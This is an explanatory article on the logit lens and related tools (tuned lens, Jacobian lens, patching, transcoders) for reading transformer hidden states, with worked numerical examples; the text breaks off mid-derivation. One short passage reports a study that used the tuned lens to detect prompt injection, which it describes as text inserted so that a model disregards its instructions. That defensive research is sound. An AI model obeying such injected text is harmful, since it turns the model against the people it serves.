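# The logit lens and its limits: reading a language model's hidden states as tokens, and tracing which components choose the output

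## How a transformer builds its next-token prediction

The logit lens is a method for examining a language model's intermediate computations. It applies the model's own output step to a vector computed partway through and produces a ranking of words, as if the model had stopped there. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, also use the output step to measure how much each part of the model adds to a predicted word's score. Both uses depend on the fact that the layers of a transformer, the dominant architecture for large language models, add their results to a running sum.

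### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A sampling procedure picks one and appends it to the text, and the model repeats the computation.

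Each input token starts as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a learned table. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every position. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes this process as a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model it studies, the grid has 34 rows above the embeddings, and each cell holds a vector of 2,560 numbers.

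Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the vector at a position the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself. Layers "read" from it by taking it as input and "write" to it by adding their output. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding the negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. Many signals have to share the stream, because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many internal units as the stream has dimensions.

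The individual numbers in the residual vector have no fixed meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. To interpret the vector, a researcher therefore needs directions to compare it with, and the model's output step provides one for each token in the vocabulary.

### Attention layers and MLP layers

Each numbered layer of a transformer contains an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called a feed-forward network. When researchers say "layer 21", they usually mean the pair.

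An attention layer moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. For the token at position $i$, a head computes a weight for each position up to and including $i$, multiplies the vectors at those positions by a learned matrix, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly shortened, the output of the attention layer in layer $l$ is

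$$a_i^{l}=\sum_{h}\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}^{l,h}\;x_j^{l-1}\,W_{OV}^{l,h}$$

where $h$ runs over the heads, $\alpha$ is the attention weight and $x_j^{l-1}$ is the residual vector at position $j$ after the previous layer. A large weight does not guarantee a large effect. As Zahedi and colleagues note, a head can give a token a high weight and still take little from it, if the vector that the weight multiplies is short.

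An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual vector by a matrix of input weights, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and uses the outcomes to scale a set of output vectors:

$$m_i^{l}=\sum_{u} n_{u}\,w_{u}$$

Here $n_u$ is the activation of neuron $u$ on this token and $w_u$ is the vector the neuron adds to the stream when active. An MLP at the last position has no direct access to the words before it. In the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Zahedi and colleagues use, an MLP at "is" can respond to Dallas only because an attention head has already brought information about Dallas to that position.

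### The residual sum

Since every layer adds its output to what was there before, the vector at the last position $n$ after the last layer $L$ is

$$x_n^{L}=e_n+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a_n^{l}+m_n^{l}\right)$$

where $e_n$ is the embedding. For the 34-layer Gemma model this makes 69 vectors: one embedding, 34 attention outputs and 34 MLP outputs. The embedding in the sum belongs to the last token alone. In the Dallas prompt it is the embedding of "is", and everything that the earlier words contribute arrives inside the $a$ and $m$ terms.

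The sum is exact, but its terms are not independent. Each layer computes its output from the vector produced by the earlier layers, so changing one early term changes many later ones.

The terms in the sum depend on the model's design. Most models normalise the input to each attention and MLP layer. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes a design that also normalises each layer's output, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) shows that design still in use. In these models, $a$ and $m$ are the normalised outputs, since those are the vectors added to the stream. In the Pythia models, each MLP runs in parallel with the attention layer beside it and takes the same input, and the sum still holds.

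Some recent architectures depart from plain addition. Attention Residuals, a method from the Kimi Team, replaces it with a weighted sum of earlier layer outputs. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to layer $l$ as $\sum_i \alpha_{l,i}v_i$, where $v_0$ is the embedding, the other $v_i$ are earlier outputs, and the weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ come from a softmax and differ from layer to layer. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports using a version that groups transformer layers into blocks of four, with plain addition within each block and a weighted sum across blocks. Hyper-connections split the stream into several parallel ones with learned mixing between them. But plain residual connections "remain ubiquitous" in large language models, according to *mHC-SSM* (2026), and the methods in the following sections assume them.

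### From the final vector to probabilities

Three operations turn the final residual vector into a prediction. The final norm rescales it. In current models this is usually RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries first. Next, the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one column $u_w$ for each token $w$ in the vocabulary, produces a score for every token:

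$$z_w=\mathrm{Norm}(x_n^{L})\cdot u_w$$

The score $z_w$ is the token's logit. It is high when the normalised vector points in the direction of the token's column. Finally, the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_w=\frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v}e^{z_v}}$$

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the tokens' probabilities, so a logit is meaningful only relative to the others. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities.

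The unembedding is linear, so applying it to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each term and adding the results. The final norm complicates this slightly, because its divisor depends on the whole vector. But holding the divisor at its value from the actual run splits every logit into a contribution from the embedding, one from each attention layer and one from each MLP layer.

### Two questions about one sum

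Because each component adds its output to the hidden state, a researcher can stop at any layer and decode the sum so far into tokens, as the logit lens does. The researcher can also assign credit to a single component by measuring how much its output adds to a token's score. The two methods can point to different places in the model.

An invented model has two layers and a final norm that changes nothing. For the prompt "The Louvre is in", the terms contribute as follows to the logits of two candidate answers.

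| Term | Adds to "Paris" | Adds to "Rome" | Running total, Paris / Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Attention, layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 / 2 |
| MLP, layer 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 / 6 |
| Attention, layer 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 / 6 |
| MLP, layer 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 / 7 |

The running total favours "Rome" until the second attention layer, which puts "Paris" ahead. That layer adds half as much to "Paris" as the first MLP layer, which makes the largest single contribution. But the first MLP layer raises "Rome" by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice between the two cities, though it may well be why the model answers with a city at all.

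Output routing here means selecting one answer over its rivals, as distinct from holding the information that an answer would contain. A component can supply information about cities, or about Paris in particular, without determining which token gets the highest logit. Testing for output routing therefore requires comparing an answer with its competitors, not just finding a high logit for the winning token.

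The embedding, for example, is a term with a modest, specific role. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. Such a model can at best predict which token tends to follow the current one. In full-sized models, the same direct path still seems to contribute some of this prediction, for instance by raising the logit for "Obama" after "Barack".

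### Interventions and transcoders

Reading the sum and dividing it up both observe the model without changing it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) classes the logit lens as a tool for identifying correlations between internal states and outputs, and turns to interventions for causal claims. Three kinds of intervention recur in this literature.

To ablate a component, a researcher replaces its activation with a value meant to remove its information, then measures how the output changes. The value may be zero, although zero is not inherently neutral for a network, or the component's average activation over a set of prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that using the average removes only the information that varies across those prompts and preserves what they share.

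Patching replaces an activation with the same component's value from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of saving a model's MLP outputs on "The Louvre is in" and inserting them into a run on "The Colosseum is in" to see which of them shift the answer from Rome towards Paris. Patching an activation from a run that gives the right answer into one that doesn't tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the answer, and patching in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results when either of two components is enough to produce the answer, because disrupting only one of them leaves the answer unchanged.

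A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream to change the model's behavior. It is often the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) adds vectors for concepts such as "bread" to the residual stream of a 62-layer Gemma 3 model and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. The paper scores whether the model reports a detection separately from whether it can name the concept after the researchers have started a "Yes" answer for it, because a vector can carry enough information to name "bread" even when the model's most likely answer is still "No".

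A transcoder is a network that researchers train to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, in order to break the layer's computation into parts. It is wider than the layer, and a training penalty keeps most of its units inactive on any given token. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 units each. In the design from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), each unit, or feature, has an encoder vector that determines how strongly it responds. The unit multiplies its decoder vector by the strength of that response and adds the result to the output.

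Transcoder features are often easier to interpret than neurons, but they belong to the substitute network and may not fully describe the original. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 openly available transcoders and found that roughly half of the active features in late layers closely match a single MLP neuron. The remaining features varied more between training runs, so they are less certain to correspond to anything definite in the model.

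### Two meanings of "gate"

The word "gate" has two meanings in work on MLP layers. One comes from the gated MLP, which most current models use, commonly in the form called SwiGLU. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes its structure. Each neuron has two inputs, and a weight matrix called the gate projection produces one of them, which passes through an activation function and then multiplies the other. Every neuron in such a layer has gate weights, whatever it responds to.

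The term "gate feature" comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, where it means a transcoder feature that promotes the default reply "No". Earlier features must suppress the gate features before the model reports a detection. The name refers to this role in choosing the answer and is unrelated to the gate projection, so a model whose MLP layers had no gate projection could still have gate features.

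## Reading a hidden state with the logit lens

A transformer normally applies its final norm and unembedding to the last residual vector. The logit lens applies them to the residual vector after an earlier layer. If $h$ stands for that vector, which papers also call a hidden state, the readout is

$$\mathrm{lens}(h)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h)\big)$$

The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and researchers usually look at the few most probable tokens. The logit lens needs no additional training, since every number in the formula comes from the model.

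The formula follows from the residual sum, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show. The model's actual logits depend on the state after layer $\ell$ plus everything that later layers add to it:

$$z=W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h_\ell+\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}F_k\Big)$$

Here $F_k$ is the combined output of the attention and MLP sublayers in layer $k$. The logit lens sets the sum over later layers to zero. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls the resulting scores "pseudo-logits" because they are the model's prediction only if later layers add nothing to the residual stream. After the last layer, the sum is empty, so the lens reproduces the model's output exactly. At any earlier layer, it gives the output the model would produce with the remaining layers removed, though the model was not trained to work without them.

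### The norm, the unembedding and the softmax

The norm has to be the one that the model uses before its unembedding, usually RMSNorm. Unlike RMSNorm, LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the entries and adds a learned bias at the end, as *further comments*, a technical note for the TransformerLens software library, explains. Subtracting the mean removes the direction in which all entries are equal from the stream, so nothing that a layer writes in that direction affects the reading.

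The learned scale is easy to overlook. Because it only multiplies each entry by a constant, one can fold it into the unembedding. If $\hat h$ is the vector after the division and $\gamma$ the scale, then

$$W_U(\gamma\odot\hat h)=\big(W_U\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big)\,\hat h$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The scale is in effect part of the unembedding. Someone who leaves it out is reading the state with a different matrix from the model's own, and the reading after the last layer will in general no longer match what the model predicts.

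The unembedding and the softmax then work as they do at the end of the model. In the formula above, the state is to the right of $W_U$, so each token's vector is a row of $W_U$. Some papers put the state on the left and store the tokens' vectors as columns, which gives the same scores.

Several papers, including *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) and the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), omit the norm from the formula. Under RMSNorm with the scale folded in, this doesn't change the ranking of tokens, because the norm divides all the scores by the same positive number, but it does change the probabilities.

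The formula also assumes that the model normalises the input to each layer but not the stream itself, as most current models do. In the older post-norm design, the model normalises the stream after every addition. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies a chess-playing network of this kind. Applying only the final norm and output step to the network's intermediate states is not enough, because those states have not gone through the normalisations that later layers would apply. The paper develops an extended lens to account for these normalisations.

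### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the vocabulary has three tokens, and the final norm is RMSNorm with no learned scale. The rows of the unembedding are (2, 0) for "Paris", (0, 2) for "Rome" and (−1, −1) for "the". The embedding is (0, 1). An attention layer adds (1, 1) and an MLP layer adds (3, −1), so the stream goes from (0, 1) to (1, 2) to (4, 1).

To read the middle state, (1, 2), we take the mean of its squared entries, which is 2.5. The square root of that is 1.58, and dividing the state by 1.58 gives (0.63, 1.26). The dot products are 1.26 for "Paris", 2.53 for "Rome" and −1.90 for "the". The softmax gives "Rome" a probability of 0.77. The same steps produce the other rows.

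| Read after | State | After the norm | Logits: Paris, Rome, the | Probabilities: Paris, Rome, the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1) | (0, 1.41) | 0, 2.83, −1.41 | 0.06, **0.93**, 0.01 |
| Attention | (1, 2) | (0.63, 1.26) | 1.26, 2.53, −1.90 | 0.22, **0.77**, 0.01 |
| MLP | (4, 1) | (1.37, 0.34) | 2.74, 0.69, −1.71 | **0.88**, 0.11, 0.01 |

The reading is "Rome" until the MLP layer changes it to "Paris". The attention layer adds the same amount in the "Paris" and "Rome" directions, but the probability of "Rome" still falls from 0.93 to 0.77. This happens because the addition lengthens the vector without changing the gap between its two entries, and the norm then divides by that length, which shrinks the gap.

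Without the norm, the top token in the first two readings would still be "Rome", but its probability would rise from 0.84 to 0.88 after the attention layer instead of falling. The last reading would be "Paris" at more than 0.99.

With LayerNorm in place of RMSNorm, the first two states both become (−1, 1), and the lens gives "Rome" at 0.87 for each. The attention layer adds (1, 1), which lies entirely in the direction that LayerNorm removes. The effect is extreme because this stream has only two dimensions, but in a real model LayerNorm removes one direction out of thousands.

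A learned scale can change which token the model predicts. If the model's RMSNorm multiplied the second entry by 5, its prediction from the final state (4, 1) would be "Rome", with probability 0.66. A lens that omitted the scale would show "Paris" at 0.88.

### States, component outputs and bare directions

The formula works on any vector of the right length, and researchers apply it to more than residual states. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* lists attention head outputs, the output vectors of MLP neurons and sparse autoencoder features among the other inputs. The meaning of the result depends on the kind of vector used.

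A residual state is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. Reading it with the logit lens shows what the model would predict if the later layers added nothing.

A component's output is one term of that sum. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes projecting the output of an attention or MLP layer before the model adds it to the stream. In the worked example, the attention output (1, 1) gives "Paris" and "Rome" about 0.50 each, and the MLP output (3, −1) gives "Paris" 0.95. These readings don't combine into the reading of the whole state, because the norm rescales each vector by its own length. The rescaling also hides the size of a component's effect. An MLP output of (0.3, −0.1) would also give "Paris" 0.95, but adding it to (1, 2) would leave "Rome" on top at 0.67. Direct logit attribution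 avoids this problem by dividing every component's output by the norm's divisor for the final state.

The logit lens can also be applied to a direction, such as a steering vector, that needn't be a term in the sum for any particular prompt. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) applies the same final norm and unembedding to ordinary residual states and to function vectors. Researchers extract function vectors from a model's activations on examples of a task and add them to the stream to make the model perform that task. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) applies the lens to the output direction of each feature in a sparse autoencoder, a network that resembles a transcoder but reproduces its own input, and takes the top 20 tokens as an explanation of the feature's role.

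Such a list shows which tokens the direction would favour if it were the whole stream. The effect of adding the direction to a real state also depends on that state and on how much of the direction is added. In the worked example, the direction (1, −1) on its own gives "Paris" at 0.87, but adding a tenth of it to the first state makes (0.1, 0.9), which the lens still reads as "Rome" at 0.91. In a full model, later layers would also respond to the added vector, and the list does not reflect that response.

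Very short vectors can give misleading results. *Backward Lens* (2024) projects gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust a model's weights, into the vocabulary. When a gradient vector was close to zero, its top tokens resembled those of the zero vector, whatever its direction. In the paper's GPT-2 examples, rescaling the vectors before projecting them produced more tokens related to the target word, "Paris". Length can matter despite the norm because software usually adds a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. For a short enough vector, that constant makes up most of the divisor, so the norm no longer restores a normal length.

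### The 2020 study of GPT-2

The method got its name from the blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), which applied it to the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2. That model has 48 layers, a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The paper *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* had used essentially the same technique a few months earlier.

The post runs GPT-2 on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and prints the top token for each position and layer in a grid. This is still the usual way to present the results, often with each cell coloured by a number such as the token's probability or rank. The original plots omit the norm's learned scale and bias, so their readout differs slightly from the formula above.

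In the early layers, the top tokens often made no sense as continuations. Later layers gave what nostalgebraist calls "shallow guesses", words with the right part of speech or style, and then better guesses. Not every position showed all of these stages. After "GPT-3, an aut", which the text continues with "oregressive", the top token in some layers was "oreceptor" before the model reached the right ending. After "model with 175", which the text continues with "billion", the top token was "million" at first and a comma at the end, so the readings converged on the model's own output rather than the correct token.

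The post measures this convergence in three ways. The simplest is whether a layer's top token matches the final top token. A second is the rank that a layer gives to the model's final answer, which shows whether the answer was already near the top. In most cases the middle layers had narrowed the candidates a great deal, even where the order was still wrong. The third is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two whole distributions:

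$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_w p_w\log\frac{p_w}{q_w}$$

If $p$ is the final distribution and $q$ is a layer's distribution, the KL divergence is zero when the two agree and large when $q$ gives little probability to tokens that $p$ favours. In the worked example, "Rome" is the top token and "Paris" is second for both of the first two states, so the top token and the rank of "Paris" don't change until the MLP layer. But the KL divergence falls from 2.19 to 1.01 (in natural-log units) when the attention layer adds its output, and then to zero after the MLP layer.

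#### The input that seemed to vanish

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so applying the lens to the embedding returns something close to the input token. Elhage and colleagues warn against expecting an unembedding to be the inverse of the embedding, despite its name. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) reports that sharing the matrix shapes the embeddings to suit the output step.

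nostalgebraist had expected the early layers to resemble the input and the late layers to resemble the output, with a gradual change in between. Instead, the KL divergence from the final output dropped sharply after the first layer and then declined smoothly. The post concluded that the model discards the input almost at once and works on predictions from then on.

Readers' comments led to a correction. KL divergence isn't a distance, because its value depends on which distribution comes first (for the first state of the worked example, 2.19 in one direction and 1.82 in the other), and going through an intermediate point can give a smaller total than going directly. Each layer's divergence from the final output therefore doesn't show how far that layer has moved from the input. At the readers' suggestion, nostalgebraist also compared each layer with the input and still found a jump after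 the first layer, but a far smaller one. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high among 50,257. How its rank changed across layers depended on context, and differed clearly among three commas in the same passage.

The first layer changes the state a great deal, but the evidence doesn't show that it discards the input. One reader suggested that the change is large because the embedding can support a guess based on a single token, while the first layer is the first to bring in the rest of the text.

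#### The word "plasma"

Another example tests copying. The prompt begins with a sentence about people using the word "plasma" for a state of matter. A second sentence repeats the phrase "when people say" and stops where "plasma" would appear again. GPT-2 correctly predicts the word, but the lens shows almost no sign of it until the last few layers, where it rises from a low rank to first place.

The model eventually copies "plasma", so it must have kept enough information about the word to do so. At the position where "plasma" first appears, the later layers still rank it unusually high. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later positions can retrieve them, but noted that this didn't explain why "G" and "PT" ranked lower when they first appeared in the other passage. At the position where the model makes its prediction, however, the lens misses the answer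 in most layers.

#### Later measures of convergence

Later studies use variations on the same measures. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), which examines models trained on protein sequences, compares each layer's distribution with the final one and measures the overlap between their top-$k$ tokens. *Steerable but Not Decodable* instead checks whether the correct answer is among a layer's top 1, 5 or 10 tokens. The two approaches can disagree when the model is wrong. For example, if the model predicts a comma after "175" but the correct token is "billion", a layer that ranks the comma first matches the model's final prediction but fails the top-1 check for the correct answer.

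A readout can also score highly by favouring common tokens. The forum post *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* tested a variant of the lens that seemed to win a comparison at 7 of 11 layers, but the variant produced only nine different top tokens across all prompts, all of them generic filler. Commas and function words are often plausible next tokens, so a ranking measure gives some credit for predicting them everywhere. It's therefore worth checking the top tokens before relying on a convergence curve.

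### Why intermediate states are readable at all

Training compares only the model's final predictions with the text, so it doesn't directly require the unembedding to produce meaningful tokens from a state at layer 20. nostalgebraist imagines a model that does the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the vector it receives. A rotation loses no information, and later layers could compensate for it, so the model's predictions would be identical. But the intermediate vectors would no longer line up with the token directions, and the lens would return nonsense.

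The worked example can show this too. Suppose the model rotated the state 90 degrees clockwise after the attention layer, storing it as (2, −1) instead of (1, 2), and the MLP layer rotated it back while adding its own output. The final prediction would still be "Paris" at 0.88, but the lens reading after attention would change from "Rome" at 0.77 to "Paris" at 0.94.

Two features of real models make such an arrangement unlikely. The first is the residual connection, which by default carries a vector through a layer unchanged without using any weights. The layer can only add to that vector. To turn (1, 2) into (2, −1), a layer would have to add (1, −3) on top of its normal output, with a different correction for every input, and a later layer would have to reverse the change.

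The second is weight decay, a penalty during training that grows with the square of each weight, and so favours many small changes over one large change. If one layer makes a change using a weight of 1, the penalty is 1, but splitting the change equally across ten layers with weights of 0.1 reduces the total penalty to 0.1. Together, the two features would explain why successive states share a coordinate system and approach the output gradually. nostalgebraist offers this as a plausible account and doesn't test it by training models without these features.

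*ARO* (2026), a paper about a training algorithm, works out which rotations the residual connection allows. Rotating the whole stream at once preserves the model's behaviour, because rotating a vector before RMSNorm gives the same result as rotating it afterwards, once the learned scale is folded into the neighbouring weights. The unembedding rotates too, so the lens gives the same output. Giving each layer its own rotation preserves the behaviour only if the vector passing through is negligible compared with what the layer adds. In the paper's test on a randomly initialised transformer with about a million parameters, a shared rotation left the predictions essentially unchanged, while independent rotations of each weight matrix changed them significantly.

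A shared coordinate system still doesn't guarantee a meaningful reading, because layers may write information in directions that the unembedding barely uses. Elhage and colleagues found that in large models the embedding and unembedding vectors concentrate in a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions. The other dimensions are free to hold intermediate results, which later layers can turn into token scores. Models vary in how much they use these other dimensions, and in some, such as the GPT-Neo family, the lens gives little useful information until near the final layer.

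### What a reading shows

A high rank for a token shows that one particular readout, the model's own output step, can decode it from the hidden state. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, uses the lens to look for words in Latin letters in the intermediate layers of models that write in other scripts. It restricts the analysis to the last ten layers and describes its findings as a signal of decodability, not as direct causal evidence.

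A fixed readout has an advantage over a classifier, or probe, trained to find information in hidden states. Belrose and colleagues note that a probe can learn to rely on features unrelated to the model's performance. The logit lens needs no extra training, so when "Paris" ranks high, the state points in a direction that would raise the score of "Paris" at the output. But the lens only detects information in the directions that the unembedding reads, so a low rank doesn't show that the information is missing, as in the "plasma" example. One reader of the 2020 post proposed training a linear map to recover the input tokens from each layer, which could find them even where the unembedding doesn't.

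A high rank also doesn't show that the model is about to produce the token. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that lets people without technical training use the lens. In one of its examples, which uses a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer 20 state at "Tower". Neither is a likely next word. The reading seems to reflect facts about the tower that may become useful later in the sentence.

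The lens also doesn't show whether the model uses the information decoded from a hidden state, so Lincroft and colleagues test this by intervening. When they patch the layer-20 state from "Tower" into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model's answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". This shows that the state, which the lens reading suggested contained information about Paris, was enough to change the answer.

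The lens can also show only single tokens, since the unembedding has one vector for each token. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, so an entry in the ranking can be at most a fragment of the word. In Lincroft and colleagues' workshop for philosophy students, one participant gave a model the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate readings ranked "steward" highly, but the top token at the final layer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

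*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) notes that its Jacobian lens has the same limit, because it also ranks single tokens and many important concepts take more than one. Variants of a short word, such as "yes", "Yes" and "yes" with a space before it, are often separate tokens. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), which tracks how models come to answer yes or no, adds up the probabilities of these variants at every layer, including the Chinese equivalents for the Qwen models.

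## Why early layers read badly, and the lenses that correct for it

The logit lens works fairly well on GPT-2, but on several later models it gave few sensible readings until near the end of the network. That failure led to two corrected lenses, the tuned lens in 2023 and the Jacobian lens in 2026. Both multiply the state by a matrix before decoding it, but they obtain the matrix differently and can give different tokens for the same state.

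### How the coordinates change with depth

Belrose and colleagues compared the hidden states of different layers in a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. For each layer, they computed a covariance matrix, which records how much each dimension varies across a sample of text and which dimensions vary together. Nearby layers had similar matrices, and the similarity fell with distance, a change they call representational drift. The matrix often changed sharply at the final layer, the only one whose states the unembedding normally receives.

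A few dimensions can dominate such a comparison. Layer 4 of the Pythia model introduces two "rogue dimensions" with far higher variance than the rest, and the smooth drift is visible only without them. These dimensions can also spoil a lens reading, because one very large entry makes the final norm shrink all the others.

Setting the later layers' output to zero also causes a problem because zero may be an unusual output for them. If these layers add roughly the same vector on every token, the rest of the model can come to rely on that vector. Without it, the state is unlike anything the final norm and unembedding handled during training.

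### GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

The GPT-Neo models were an early case of failure. In 2021 nostalgebraist tried to improve the readings by putting the last transformer layer back before decoding:

$$\mathrm{lens}^{\mathrm{ext}}(h)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h+F_L(h))\big)$$

Even with this extension, Belrose and colleagues' example for GPT-Neo-2.7B has no interpretable predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token in more than half of the layers was instead often the input token itself, which is rarely a plausible continuation.

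Readings that look sensible can still be biased. On average over many positions, the logit lens gives some tokens much more probability than the model's final output does, and others much less. Belrose and colleagues measured this gap as the KL divergence between the two averages and found that it was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final outputs of the Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits.

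A bias of that size makes it hard to read the logit lens's output at successive layers as gradual updates to a prediction. If each change were a response to new evidence, no one could know its direction beforehand. But anyone who knows the bias can predict which tokens will gain probability in later layers, whatever the text.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a trained matrix and a trained constant vector for each layer:

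$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h)=\mathrm{lens}(A_\ell h+b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ takes the place of the average output of the later layers, and the matrix $A_\ell$ translates the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those of the final layer. If $p$ is the model's final distribution, training looks for the values that minimise the average divergence between it and the lens:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(p\,\|\,\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\Big]$$

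The model's weights stay fixed during training, which starts with $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix, so that it leaves its input unchanged, and runs for 250 steps. A full set of maps took less than an hour to train on eight A40 GPUs. The lens is trained to match the model's output distribution, not the true next token, so correcting the model's mistakes does not reduce its loss.

Belrose and colleagues (2023) tested the tuned lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters. It was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better throughout. It also gave usable readings on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A map trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with a small loss of accuracy. The loss was larger between layers whose covariance matrices were less alike (rank correlation of −0.78), which supports the view that drift is a large part of the problem.

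A trained map could still use patterns in the state that the model ignores. To check this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed the same directions from the model's own states. At layer 18 of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction that had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model.

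They also tried using the lens to detect prompt injection, an attack that inserts text into a prompt to make the model disregard its instructions. The detector checked for unusual changes in the predictions from layer to layer. It was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks, but a simpler detector that used only the states of a middle layer did equally well on those five.

### The Jacobian lens

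The tuned lens gives an early estimate of the model's output, which is a drawback for someone who wants to know what a layer has computed so far. Suppose the model must identify Mars before it can answer "red" to a question about a planet's colour. The training objective rewards the lens for showing "red" at every layer, including layers where the model has only identified Mars.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, proposes a matrix that doesn't come from matching the output. It starts from a small change $\delta$ to the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change affects the final-layer state at that position and, through attention, at later positions $t'$. To first order, the effect is linear:

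$$\Delta h_{\mathrm{final},t'}\approx\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\;\delta$$

The matrix of derivatives on the right is a Jacobian. It differs from prompt to prompt and from one pair of positions to another, so the method takes an average:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\mathrm{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

$$\mathrm{lens}_J(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

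Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix $I$ gives back the logit lens. The residual sum makes clear what this leaves out. At a single position the final state is $h_\ell$ plus the outputs $F_k$ of the later layers, so its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}=I+\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\frac{\partial F_k}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

The identity matrix represents the direct path along the residual stream, which is all that the logit lens keeps. The other terms describe how the later layers respond to a small change in the state. A position after $t$ has no direct path from that state, so the whole effect passes through attention.

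The rotated model from the previous section stored (1, 2) as (2, −1) until the MLP layer rotated it back. If what the MLP layer adds doesn't vary with small changes in the state, the Jacobian is exactly the reverse rotation, so the J-lens turns (2, −1) back into (1, 2) and gives "Rome", where the logit lens gave "Paris".

#### Fitting the matrix

By default, Gurnee and colleagues average their matrix over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. Each sequence needs one backward pass, the computation that produces gradients in training, per dimension of the residual stream. In their experiments, they take the derivative of the second-to-last layer's state because including the last layer sometimes added noisy tokens to the readings. A matrix averaged over only ten sequences already outperformed the logit lens and the tuned lens in their tests.

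They average because the Jacobian for one prompt mixes the model's general disposition to use a word with whatever that prompt does with it. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. They show that the strength with which $J_\ell$ passes on a unit direction $v$ is a product of three numbers:

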